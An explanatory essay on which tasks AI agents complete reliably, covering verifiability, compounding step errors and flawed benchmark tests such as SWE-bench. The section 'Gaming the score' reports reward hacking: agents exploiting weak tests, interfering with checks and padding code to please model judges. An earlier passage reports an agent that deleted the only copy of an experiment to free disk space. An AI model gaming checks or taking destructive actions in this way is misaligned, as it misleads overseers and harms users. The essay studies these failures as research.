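# The verifiability frontier: which tasks AI agents complete reliably, and how errors compound over long tasks

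## Agents, steps and what counts as success

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works towards a goal by acting repeatedly instead of giving one answer. It might run a command, read the result and then edit a file, and it continues until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Agents now complete some programming and mathematics tasks that would take a skilled person days, but they fail at others that look easier, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has put forward two ideas that bear on this pattern. He argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where a machine can check the result, and that reliability improves slowly: getting from 90% success to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes as much again.

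### The loop and the harness

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he settled on after collecting 211 others on Twitter. A tool here is any action the model can request, such as running a program or opening a web page. The model itself only writes text. When that text contains a tool request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing again. This growing record also serves as short-term memory, because it lets earlier actions inform later ones.

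The harness is the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists its parts: the loop itself, a sealed-off space in which commands run, a store for notes, rules for retrying after a failure, and sometimes the coordination of several helper agents. The choice of harness can matter a good deal. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in four harnesses on the same 203 software upgrades, and its success rate ranged from 34.5% to 49.3%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash in three harnesses, the spread was only two percentage points. An agent's success rate therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also notes.

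Harnesses also go out of date, because they include workarounds for weaknesses that the next model may not have. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers made the harness clear the text from time to time.

A step is one unit of the agent's work that can be right or wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts one turn of the agent's loop as a step, where a turn is a thought, an action and the observation that comes back. The 2,518 runs in the study averaged 28 steps for repairing software, 33 for command-line work and 10 for analysing biological data, and the longest reached 200. Someone else might count "update the refund code" as a single step even if it takes ten turns, so a figure for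 accuracy per step means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a step.

Much of agents' skill comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after a language model has learned to predict text that people have written. The model gets a problem, such as a program with a bug, and makes several attempts to solve it. Software scores each attempt, for instance by running the program's tests. The training procedure then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, making what it wrote in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it wrote in low-scoring ones less likely.

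To train a small error-finding model, Rahman and colleagues used a version of this procedure that takes four attempts at each problem and compares each score with the average of the four. If all four score zero, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. Training of this kind therefore needs scores that vary, and it needs so many that in practice a machine has to do most of the scoring. Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) excerpts, described training against automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage in building language models that year.

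### A payment upgrade in twenty steps

Suppose an online shop takes card payments through a library, a package of code that a payment company publishes. The shop tells an agent to upgrade to the library's newest version without changing how the shop behaves. The new version renames some functions and changes the format of some replies, so the shop's own code has to change. The shop also has a webhook, a web address where the payment company sends notices about events such as completed payments.

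The table breaks the job into twenty steps. The example is invented but loosely follows *Upgrade your integration*, a guide for programmers from the payment company Stripe. An automatic check is any procedure that can determine whether a result is correct without a person looking at it.

| Step | What the agent does | Automatic check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and settles what "upgraded" has to mean | No |
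| 2 | Looks up the version now in use | Yes: a file records it |
| 3 | Picks the target version | No |
| 4 | Reads the list of changes and notes those that affect the shop | No |
| 5 | Finds every use of the library in the code | In part: a text search can miss indirect uses |
| 6 | Runs the existing tests before changing anything | Yes |
| 7 | Decides on the order of work | No |
| 8 | Raises the version number and installs the library | Yes: installation works or fails |
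| 9 | Edits the code that takes payments | Yes: tests |
| 10 | Edits the code that handles subscriptions | Yes: tests |
| 11 | Edits helper functions that pass the library's replies along | In part: only where a test reaches them |
| 12 | Runs the tests | Yes |
| 13 | Works out why some of them fail | No |
| 14 | Repairs the code and runs the tests again | Yes |
| 15 | Updates the made-up replies that the tests rely on | No: tests can pass on unrealistic data |
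| 16 | Creates a second webhook address, switched off | Yes: the account settings show it |
| 17 | Changes the code to tell the two addresses apart, then moves over | In part: trial notices |
| 18 | Makes a trial purchase with a test card | Yes: a payment record exists or does not |
| 19 | Compares charges and receipts with those from before | In part: if someone has written the comparison |
| 20 | Writes a summary for the person who will review the work | No |

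Nine of the twenty steps have an automatic check, four have a partial one, and seven have none. Four of those seven come before the agent changes any code, and any errors made there carry into the rest of the job.

A "yes" in the table does not guarantee success, because an agent still has to run the check properly and read the result correctly. Liang and Ho, two Stripe employees, gave agents an upgrade much like this one in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* Some agents tested their work by requesting a customer who did not exist, then took the resulting error as proof that the connection worked. A more successful run first created realistic test data and tested with it. Work can also pass properly run checks and still fail. Luo and colleagues cite a case from September 2026 in which an automated upgrade at Spotify passed the existing safety checks and then failed in front of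 users.

The same researchers measured how often agents complete such jobs. Their 203 tasks came from public projects in which a bot had raised a version number and a person then had to repair the code. Each agent received the old code, an instruction to upgrade and an hour to do it. The researchers judged success with tests that the agent never saw. To make sure the tests measured the right thing, they kept only upgrades where the tests failed with the new version alone, failed with the human repair alone, and passed with both.

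The best of the ten combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, solved 49.3% of the tasks, and all ten failed the same 65 tasks. Newer models would probably do better. The study uses one, GPT-6 Astra, but only to settle disagreements about why runs failed. Still, these are routine maintenance tasks, and even the best combination failed about half of them despite being able to run tests as it worked.

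### A wrong step, a wrong plan, a misunderstood goal

An agent can know what the shop wants, have a sensible plan, and still get a step wrong. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to something rather than just read. The choice must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. In the payment example, skimming the list of changes would not count as an error, but an edit based on that skimming would.

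Luo and colleagues report a case in which a new version of a library stored identification numbers in a larger format. Two agents had the right idea and made the change where the code connects to the library, but they left in place a helper function further in that converted the numbers back. The researchers found incomplete work of this sort in 36.5% of 1,262 failed runs, making it the most common fault.

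Agents can still fail often when they have good plans. In an experiment reported in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), people wrote the plans and a language model only had to carry them out on websites, but it finished 36.4% of the tasks.

An agent with a wrong plan can perform each action competently and still fail, because the actions are the wrong ones or come in the wrong order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes much the same distinction, separating a goal that an agent has broken down badly from a single action that goes wrong under a good plan. In the webhook steps, the wrong order alone can cause a failure. Stripe tells programmers to create the second address switched off, change the code to ignore it, and only then switch it on, because from that moment every notice arrives twice. An agent that switches it on before changing the code may cause the shop to send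 two parcels for one payment.

Agents' plans often go wrong. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes, of which 45.1% were faulty actions and 24.0% were faulty planning. Only about a third of the faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from the agent's earlier mistakes. The first mistake in a run was an error of reasoning or planning 46% of the time.

The agent can also misunderstand what the user fundamentally wants, which *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) treats as a separate category. For example, an agent told to upgrade the library without changing the shop's behaviour might replace the payment form with a newer one that the payment company recommends. The trial purchase would still go through, even though the new form violates the instruction. Tests catch such a misunderstanding only if their author foresaw it.

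Published figures probably understate this kind of failure. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use jobs that are well defined and easy to verify, while at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

In practice, the categories of error can be hard to tell apart. The agent that took an error message for success could be said to have made a bad test or to have had a poor idea of what "working" means. Two AI judges that sorted the mistakes for Rahman and colleagues agreed reasonably well on ten broad families of error, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but scored only 0.30 on the exact type of mistake.

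### One step right, the whole job right

Step accuracy is the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. End-to-end success is the probability that the agent completes the whole task correctly. The shop cares about end-to-end success, and high step accuracy does not guarantee it, since one bad edit among twenty good steps can make the shop charge customers the wrong amount.

One wrong step does not always ruin the task. A failing test at step 12 can reveal a mistake from step 9, which the agent can then fix at step 14. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on its own for this reason, and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In about 43% of failed runs, they could find no single decisive error, and problems built up gradually.

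Evaluators also have to define success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A partly correct result may also count as a failure. In one exercise by Liang and Ho, agents had to work out the settings behind ready-made payment pages and got more than 80% of them right. Liang and Ho write that, for a business that takes payments, a mostly correct integration is a failure.

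An agent can cause harm during a task and still receive a full pass. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find and completed its task. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Which tasks, and why length hurts

In late 2026 the best agents can do very large tasks. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports Karpathy's view that work that once took some of the most experienced professionals years now takes weeks, and that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can readily review. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reaches a similar judgement about software engineering, but limits it to tasks that are easy to verify. It adds that the tasks agents complete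 nine times out of ten are much shorter.

That leaves two things to explain, and one is why agents do worse on longer tasks. An agent that can complete each of the twenty steps separately may still fail to complete all twenty in a row. Chen and colleagues call the difference between these two abilities the "horizon gap".

The other question is why agents do so well at some tasks and so poorly at others. In April 2026 Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, said that the best coding agent OpenAI sells could spend an hour restructuring an entire codebase while the company's free voice assistant fumbled simple questions. This compares a strong model with a weak one, but his explanation doesn't depend on the comparison. In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, he argues that progress is fastest on tasks a model can practise, where it can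 start afresh, make many attempts easily and be scored automatically. His own terms are "verifiability" and the "jagged" frontier. "Verifiability frontier" combines them to name the boundary between the tasks that automatic checking has enabled agents to do reliably and the tasks it has not.

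## What makes a task verifiable

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether someone could write down exact rules for it. He calls this property specifiability. Typing, bookkeeping and the work of people employed to do arithmetic all had it. Programmers turned the rules into code, which he calls Software 1.0.

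Developers create a neural network without writing the rules it follows. They choose an objective, such as the share of pictures the network labels correctly, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does well on that objective. Karpathy calls the result Software 2.0. He argues that the best predictor of whether such software can automate a task is verifiability, meaning whether the model can practise the task and get a score for each attempt. Bug fixing is verifiable because a computer can check whether the repaired program passes its tests, even though no one can specify rules for fixing every bug.

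Karpathy expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a right answer. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that need real-world knowledge, context and common sense. For these tasks, a model has to rely on skills that happen to carry over from other training or on imitating people, which he considers a weaker method.

Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure viewing time exactly, so a model can learn to increase it whether or not viewers are glad they watched. His definition requires a score, but that score need not measure what anyone wants.

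### Why training needs all three conditions

Karpathy requires the environment in which a model practises to be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

A task is resettable if the model can start a new attempt. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so they all have to begin from the same state. In programming, software restores a saved copy of the code before each attempt. If one attempt began with files that another had half repaired, it might score higher because of the head start, and training would reinforce the wrong actions.

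"Efficient" means that the model can make many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, four tries produce a success about 4% of the time, and 64 tries about 47%. Otherwise every try fails and the model learns nothing. Making many attempts therefore lets a model learn from problems it rarely solves.

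This condition is harder to meet on long tasks, because each attempt takes more time and compute and may still produce only one score. In their survey of research, Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail score at the end becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. It doesn't show which of a hundred actions determined the outcome. Researchers have responded by also scoring intermediate steps, which requires more checks.

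A task is rewardable if an automated process can score any attempt at it. People can score attempts too, but not quickly enough for training. If a training run used 100,000 attempts and a person needed ten minutes to mark each one, marking would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

### Solving and checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of solving a problem with the effort of checking an answer. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it. Some proposals are harder to check than to make. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

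Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that the two rise in proportion. A task is verifiable, in this account, to the extent that it has five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through checking at once
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
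- the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them

Wei's speed and scale conditions roughly match Karpathy's efficiency condition. Wei also requires that the check track real quality, which Karpathy's three conditions don't include. Wei does not list the ability to reset the task, though training by repeated attempts requires it.

Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. As Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular.

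Training also depends less on the gap between solving and checking than on how much work the check takes. Checking a 900-digit sum may be as much work as adding the numbers, but a computer does either almost instantly, so the task meets all of Karpathy's conditions. Conversely, a check can take far less work than the task it judges and still be too much work to repeat thousands of times.

People can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Once someone has written the key or the tests, people can use them to score any number of attempts.

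For coding agents, the advantage of checking over solving may be disappearing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that agents now write complicated programs easily and that checking them reliably has become the harder part. Any test or judge is a proxy for what the user intended, and users often can't fully state that intention until they see a result that violates it. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a given way. That rules out a universal checker, but programmers can still prove particular programs correct.

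### Who can check, and when

People use "verifiable" to mean at least three things. A developer training a model may mean that software can score its attempts. Someone running an agent may mean that the agent can check its work before it finishes. A customer may mean that a person can judge the result afterwards.

Competition mathematics problems can be easier to check during training than in use. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim contrasts problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, with problems that software can score only by using an answer key. During training on competition problems, a program compares the model's final answer with the key. When a student later gives the model a new problem, there is no key, so the model must find another way to check its answer. A teacher can still judge the answer by reading the working, but that takes time.

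A person can check a biography afterwards, even though software can't score it in training. According to a commentary published by O'Reilly, the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some big errors and many subtle ones that only he would have noticed. The commentary raises the question of whether a checking system would have to contact Bray before approving the text.

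The checks available to an agent may also miss errors that an experienced person would notice. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) describes an app he built in which users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who signed in with one address and paid with another would not get the credits. A trial purchase using the same address for both would have missed the error.

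### Six tasks, condition by condition

A task can meet some of Karpathy's conditions but not others. In the table, "formal proof" means a proof written in a language that a proof-checking program can read.

| Task | Can the model start afresh? | Can it make many attempts? | Can software score each attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code with tests | Yes | Usually | Yes, for behaviour the tests cover |
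| Launching a costly AI training run | The settings, but not the time or money | No | Yes, once the run has finished |
| Medical treatment plan | No | No | In part: records show outcomes, not causes |
| Business strategy | No | No | In part: profit, for example |
| Essay | Yes | Yes | Only by a disputable standard |

Formal proofs come closest to the ideal because a program checks every step, though a person still has to confirm that the proven statement is the one mathematicians intended. Code with tests comes next, but the tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

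The costly training run fails mainly on efficiency. Software can score the finished model on standard tests, but each run takes weeks and a large budget, so nobody can repeat it thousands of times for an agent to learn from the results. Developers could have the agent practise on small, cheap runs instead. Those would be verifiable, but they would be a different task, since settings that work at small scale may fail at large scale.

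A treatment plan is even harder to verify. A doctor cannot return a patient to their condition before treatment, or try a hundred plans on the same person. Recovery doesn't show that the plan worked either, because the patient might have recovered anyway. Some parts of the plan are easier to check. For example, software can compare a dose with the recommended limit.

People may not agree on what makes a business strategy successful. One owner may want profit this year, while another wants to outlast a competitor. A simulated market would let a model start over and try again without limit, but the model would then learn to succeed in the simulation, which may not carry over to a real market.

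The essay fully meets two conditions and lacks only a good way to score it. Karpathy said in 2026 that almost everything can be made verifiable "to some extent" and suggested that a council of language models could judge writing reasonably well.

The Qwen Team tested such judges on web design, which poses a similar problem. Language models scored web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks, using checklists that averaged about 26 items per task. The judges' rankings of the eight models had correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. In individual comparisons, though, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Errors on single pages can cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, but training relies on the scores of single attempts.

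The team then trained models using such judges. When a judge saw only the code and screenshots of the page, models learned to write increasingly long code because length raised the score. This did not happen with a judge based on software that clicked through the page in a browser.

The Qwen Team thinks a good check needs to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit. Most existing checks meet two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges cover more of it and are also easy to run at scale, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit, but too slow to use at scale.

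### When tests pass bad work and fail good work

Much of the evidence on faulty checks comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and submits a change, called a patch. Software then checks the patch by running tests that came with the human fix, which are hidden from the agent.

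*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that had passed every test, all written by SWE-agent running GPT-4, then at the top of SWE-bench's public ranking. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the human fix. In 32.67% of cases, the issue report or its comments already gave the solution away. Another 31.08% of the patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, but passed because the tests were too weak. Removing both groups lowered the system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

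Leaks and weak tests explain only part of that fall. The original score counted 286 solved tasks, and the researchers set aside 35 of them because they could not confirm from the logs that every test had passed. The system might also have solved some of the leaked tasks without the leaks. The figures describe a 2024 system, but they showed that passing the tests could be much weaker evidence of a correct solution than it appeared.

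Later studies found smaller but still substantial effects. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that running all of a project's tests lowered agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 highest-scoring entries.

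Tests also reject correct work. One SWE-bench Verified task is to fix a date-entry form that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test passes only if the code returns exactly the text "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions. A patch that stops the crash but returns another sensible value fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that demanded a particular way of writing the fix or checked for features the description left out. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, though the 362 that were not audited may include more flawed ones.

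OpenAI found leaked solutions too, this time in the training data. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

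Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to find tasks with overly strict tests. They flagged a task if both models, after comparing its description with its tests, judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 highest-scoring entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the other Verified tasks.

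To check whether the failed patches were correct, the researchers had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some may have passed only because the tests were easier. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that strict tests had rejected many correct patches.

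During training, a test that passes wrong work teaches the model to repeat it, and a test that fails correct work teaches the model to avoid it. The Qwen Team used a language model to filter out training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Models trained on the remaining tasks did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third.

### What reviewers accept

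Even a test that correctly confirms a fix doesn't show that a project would want it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people. The projects had accepted the human-written patches years before. The maintainers did not know which patches came from a model.

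The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem.

The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

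Maintainers sometimes reject code for reasons unrelated to how it behaves. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected proposals from coding agents. In 31% of them, the problem was with the proposal as a whole, for example because someone had already submitted the same work or the maintainers did not want the feature. The code in these proposals could still pass any test of its behaviour.

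Human reviewers sometimes accept changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 changes that coding agents wrote to speed up software and that maintainers accepted. Nine of them produced no significant gain or slowed the software down. Of the 28 changes with usable tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so passing them couldn't show that the change had made the software faster.

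### Gaming the score

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it might find a copy of the official solution, or interfere with the tests instead of fixing the program. Training can encourage this even if the model has no intention to cheat. If a few attempts pass by a shortcut, training makes the shortcut more likely, just as it would a sound method. More training against a flawed check gives the model more chances to find the flaws.

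An agent can pass a check it should have failed without trying to game it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that received credit for writing seven requested tests in a new file, although the task required them in an existing one. The paper attributes the pass to a weak check, because there was no evidence that the agent was exploiting it. A better check would fix this case, but a model that looks for shortcuts may find a way around the better check too.

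Developers therefore also check how an agent got its result. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), software tested each patch during training in a separate environment so that the agent could not carry over changes to the test system. A language model then examined the patches that passed, and any it classified as a successful hack earned no reward.

The Qwen Team compared training with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious shortcuts. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of tasks solved without a shortcut fell sharply. With it, that share averaged about 61% across three benchmarks, compared with 40% without it. The same monitor produced these figures, so a task solved with a shortcut it missed would be counted as solved without one. The team kept updating its list of shortcuts during training because stronger models found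 new ones, and it concludes that no fixed way of scoring stays reliable as models improve. A task that can safely be used to reward one model may therefore need a better check for the next.

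## Does verifiability explain which tasks agents do well?

Karpathy's essay leaves some steps of its reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Reinforcement learning has produced most of the recent gains in what agents can do.
2. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic score.
3. Skill gained on scored tasks spreads only a little to tasks that software can't score.
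4. So agents do well where software can check the result, and worse elsewhere.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises, which are about gains and imply only that agents *improve* faster at checkable tasks. A model that has only learned to predict text can already write a passable letter, although nobody scored its letters.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in the organisation's original study of task length, agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those where mistakes are permanent or success is hard to measure. But they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks, contrary to what the argument predicts. This is only a weak test of the argument, because software could score the messy tasks too.

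### The pattern in 2026

Mathematics is the argument's best example. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17.4 million lines long, and *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Shortening a proof is nearly ideal for an agent because the proof checker can check after any cut whether the shorter version still proves the theorem. Anthropic also proved that VP and VNP are different, settling a long-open question about how hard some polynomials are to compute.

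Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave agents two software projects, each of which might take a person three to thirty years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. In one project, their program came close to or beat a large commercial one in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was also low quality, and the agents didn't have to improve it to pass any test.

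For the other half of the pattern, the most direct evidence comes from METR. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the organisation's tests of skills that matter for AI research. The update includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two of them:

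- Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse at it than people.

Neither task has an automatic check. Software can confirm that an evaluation runs, but people have to judge whether it reveals something worth knowing about models. A philosophical argument can be grammatical, relevant and even valid, and still rest on a premise that a careful reader would reject.

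However, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, the bar is presumably set below usefulness.

Some users describe the same contrast within a single model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the release that the new models were very smart and that the company had more work to do to make them nice to work with.

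Opinions on writing are more mixed. thezvi thinks AI is still remarkably bad at it, but quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calling Google's Gemini Neon great at it. They can disagree like this because writing has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can settle a dispute about a proof.

### Did reinforcement learning produce the gains?

MIT Technology Review credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Greenblatt raised his estimate of how well reinforcement learning works after seeing agents finish software projects he had not expected them to manage yet. The timing of the gains also fits Karpathy's account that training on checkable rewards took off in 2025.

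The effect of that stage is hard to separate from everything else that labs changed at the same time. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, has also continued to improve. thezvi notes that OpenAI recently published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models, a measure of how poorly they predict real text, has fallen over time. In early 2026 Greenblatt expected most of that year's increase in computing power for training to go into pretraining, and expected large returns from it.

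This objection weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Greenblatt thinks that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where labs have applied a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, unscored skills improve at the pace of pretraining, while reinforcement learning makes scored skills improve faster. That would still produce the pattern in the argument's conclusion, but as a difference in speed. Progress in pretraining could also improve agents' judgment without anyone inventing a new check.

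A more serious difficulty is that checks provide scores during training and also let an agent find and fix its own mistakes while it works. Greenblatt describes agents that write tests and then spend a very long time improving their work against them. An agent that sometimes gets confused can still finish, because most of its mistakes show up in the tests. So agents would do better on checkable tasks even if reinforcement learning had never used those checks.

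Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups to separate these effects:

| Tasks | Can developers score attempts in training? | Can the agent check its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to verify | Yes | Yes |
| Scored only by the developer | Yes | Not easily |
| Hard to check | Not easily | Not easily |

A competition problem with a hidden answer key belongs in the middle row. If scores in training mattered most, agents should do nearly as well in the middle row as in the top one, and much worse in the bottom one. Greenblatt instead sees the large drop between the top row and the middle one. This is one experienced user's impression, and he offers no measurements. But if he is right, Karpathy reaches a roughly correct conclusion for the wrong reason, and much of the advantage on verifiable tasks comes from agents checking their work as they go.

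Greenblatt gives similar evidence in the same post, estimating that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is around twenty times greater for easily checked software work than for METR's set of tasks. Software can also score METR's tasks, so automatic scoring cannot explain the difference. He attributes most of it to how easily agents can check and improve their own work, and to METR's remaining unsolved tasks being less typical of software engineering.

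### Does training need an automatic score?

In practice, verifiability does explain which tasks agents do well, because there are too many attempts for people to score, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed. This doesn't settle how good the score has to be.

Developers can score work that has no right answer by writing down criteria and having a language model judge whether each attempt meets them. The Qwen Team's checklists for web pages work this way. If such judging is good enough for training, developers can train models on essays, plans and advice, and any task with a decent checklist will become checkable.

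But the model then learns to do whatever earns a high score from the judge. In the Qwen Team's experiments, models padded their code when the judge saw only code and screenshots. thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Written criteria reduce the problem by tying the judge to particular features of the work, but someone still has to choose those features. A proposed AI evaluation could satisfy every item on a checklist, with clear instructions, working code and a sensible scoring rule, and still be of no use to METR's staff.

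So the premise holds in a weaker form. Training needs a score, and the resulting skill is only as good as that score. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, as Karpathy accepts.

It also makes the argument harder to test. Mediocre essays are evidence against the argument if scoring by a panel of language models makes essay writing a verifiable task, and evidence for it if not. Anyone using verifiability to predict performance has to decide which scores count as checks before looking at how well the models do.

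Cost limits training as well as quality. Greenblatt points out that developers can't run reinforcement learning on attempts that each use as many resources as an agent's largest real jobs. He thinks skill learned on smaller jobs might carry over without much trouble. That would help with checkable but expensive work, though it again relies on transfer, the argument's least certain premise.

### Does the skill spread to unscored tasks?

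Greenblatt thinks verifiability mostly doesn't explain which tasks agents do well, at least when it comes to taste, his term for making reasonable choices when the right one isn't obvious. He finds that agents' taste improves much more slowly than their general ability to get things done, and doesn't currently carry over well from one field to another.

His experience with automating research on AI safety supports this. When the work was fairly straightforward, agents completed sizeable parts of small projects that would have taken an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was that they made somewhat bad choices or treated a result as good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which added a lot of low-value work.

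Models also show poor taste in software engineering, where labs have trained them heavily. Greenblatt calls it a major obstacle to good code even when the task is very well specified. If a model can practise on huge numbers of programming problems and still structure its programs badly, then skill at the scored parts of a job does not automatically carry over to the unscored parts. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

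There is good reason to expect some transfer, though, because most scored tasks contain unscored steps. In the payment upgrade from the first section, no automatic check covers step 13, in which the agent works out why some tests fail. But if training rewards only attempts that end with working code, it also rewards correct diagnoses, because wrong ones seldom lead to working code. The model gets practice at forming a hypothesis, looking for evidence and revising the hypothesis, which is also useful in work that nobody can score. Training improves judgment most where a bad judgment makes the final check fail. A badly structured program can pass every test, so this kind of training does little to improve structure.

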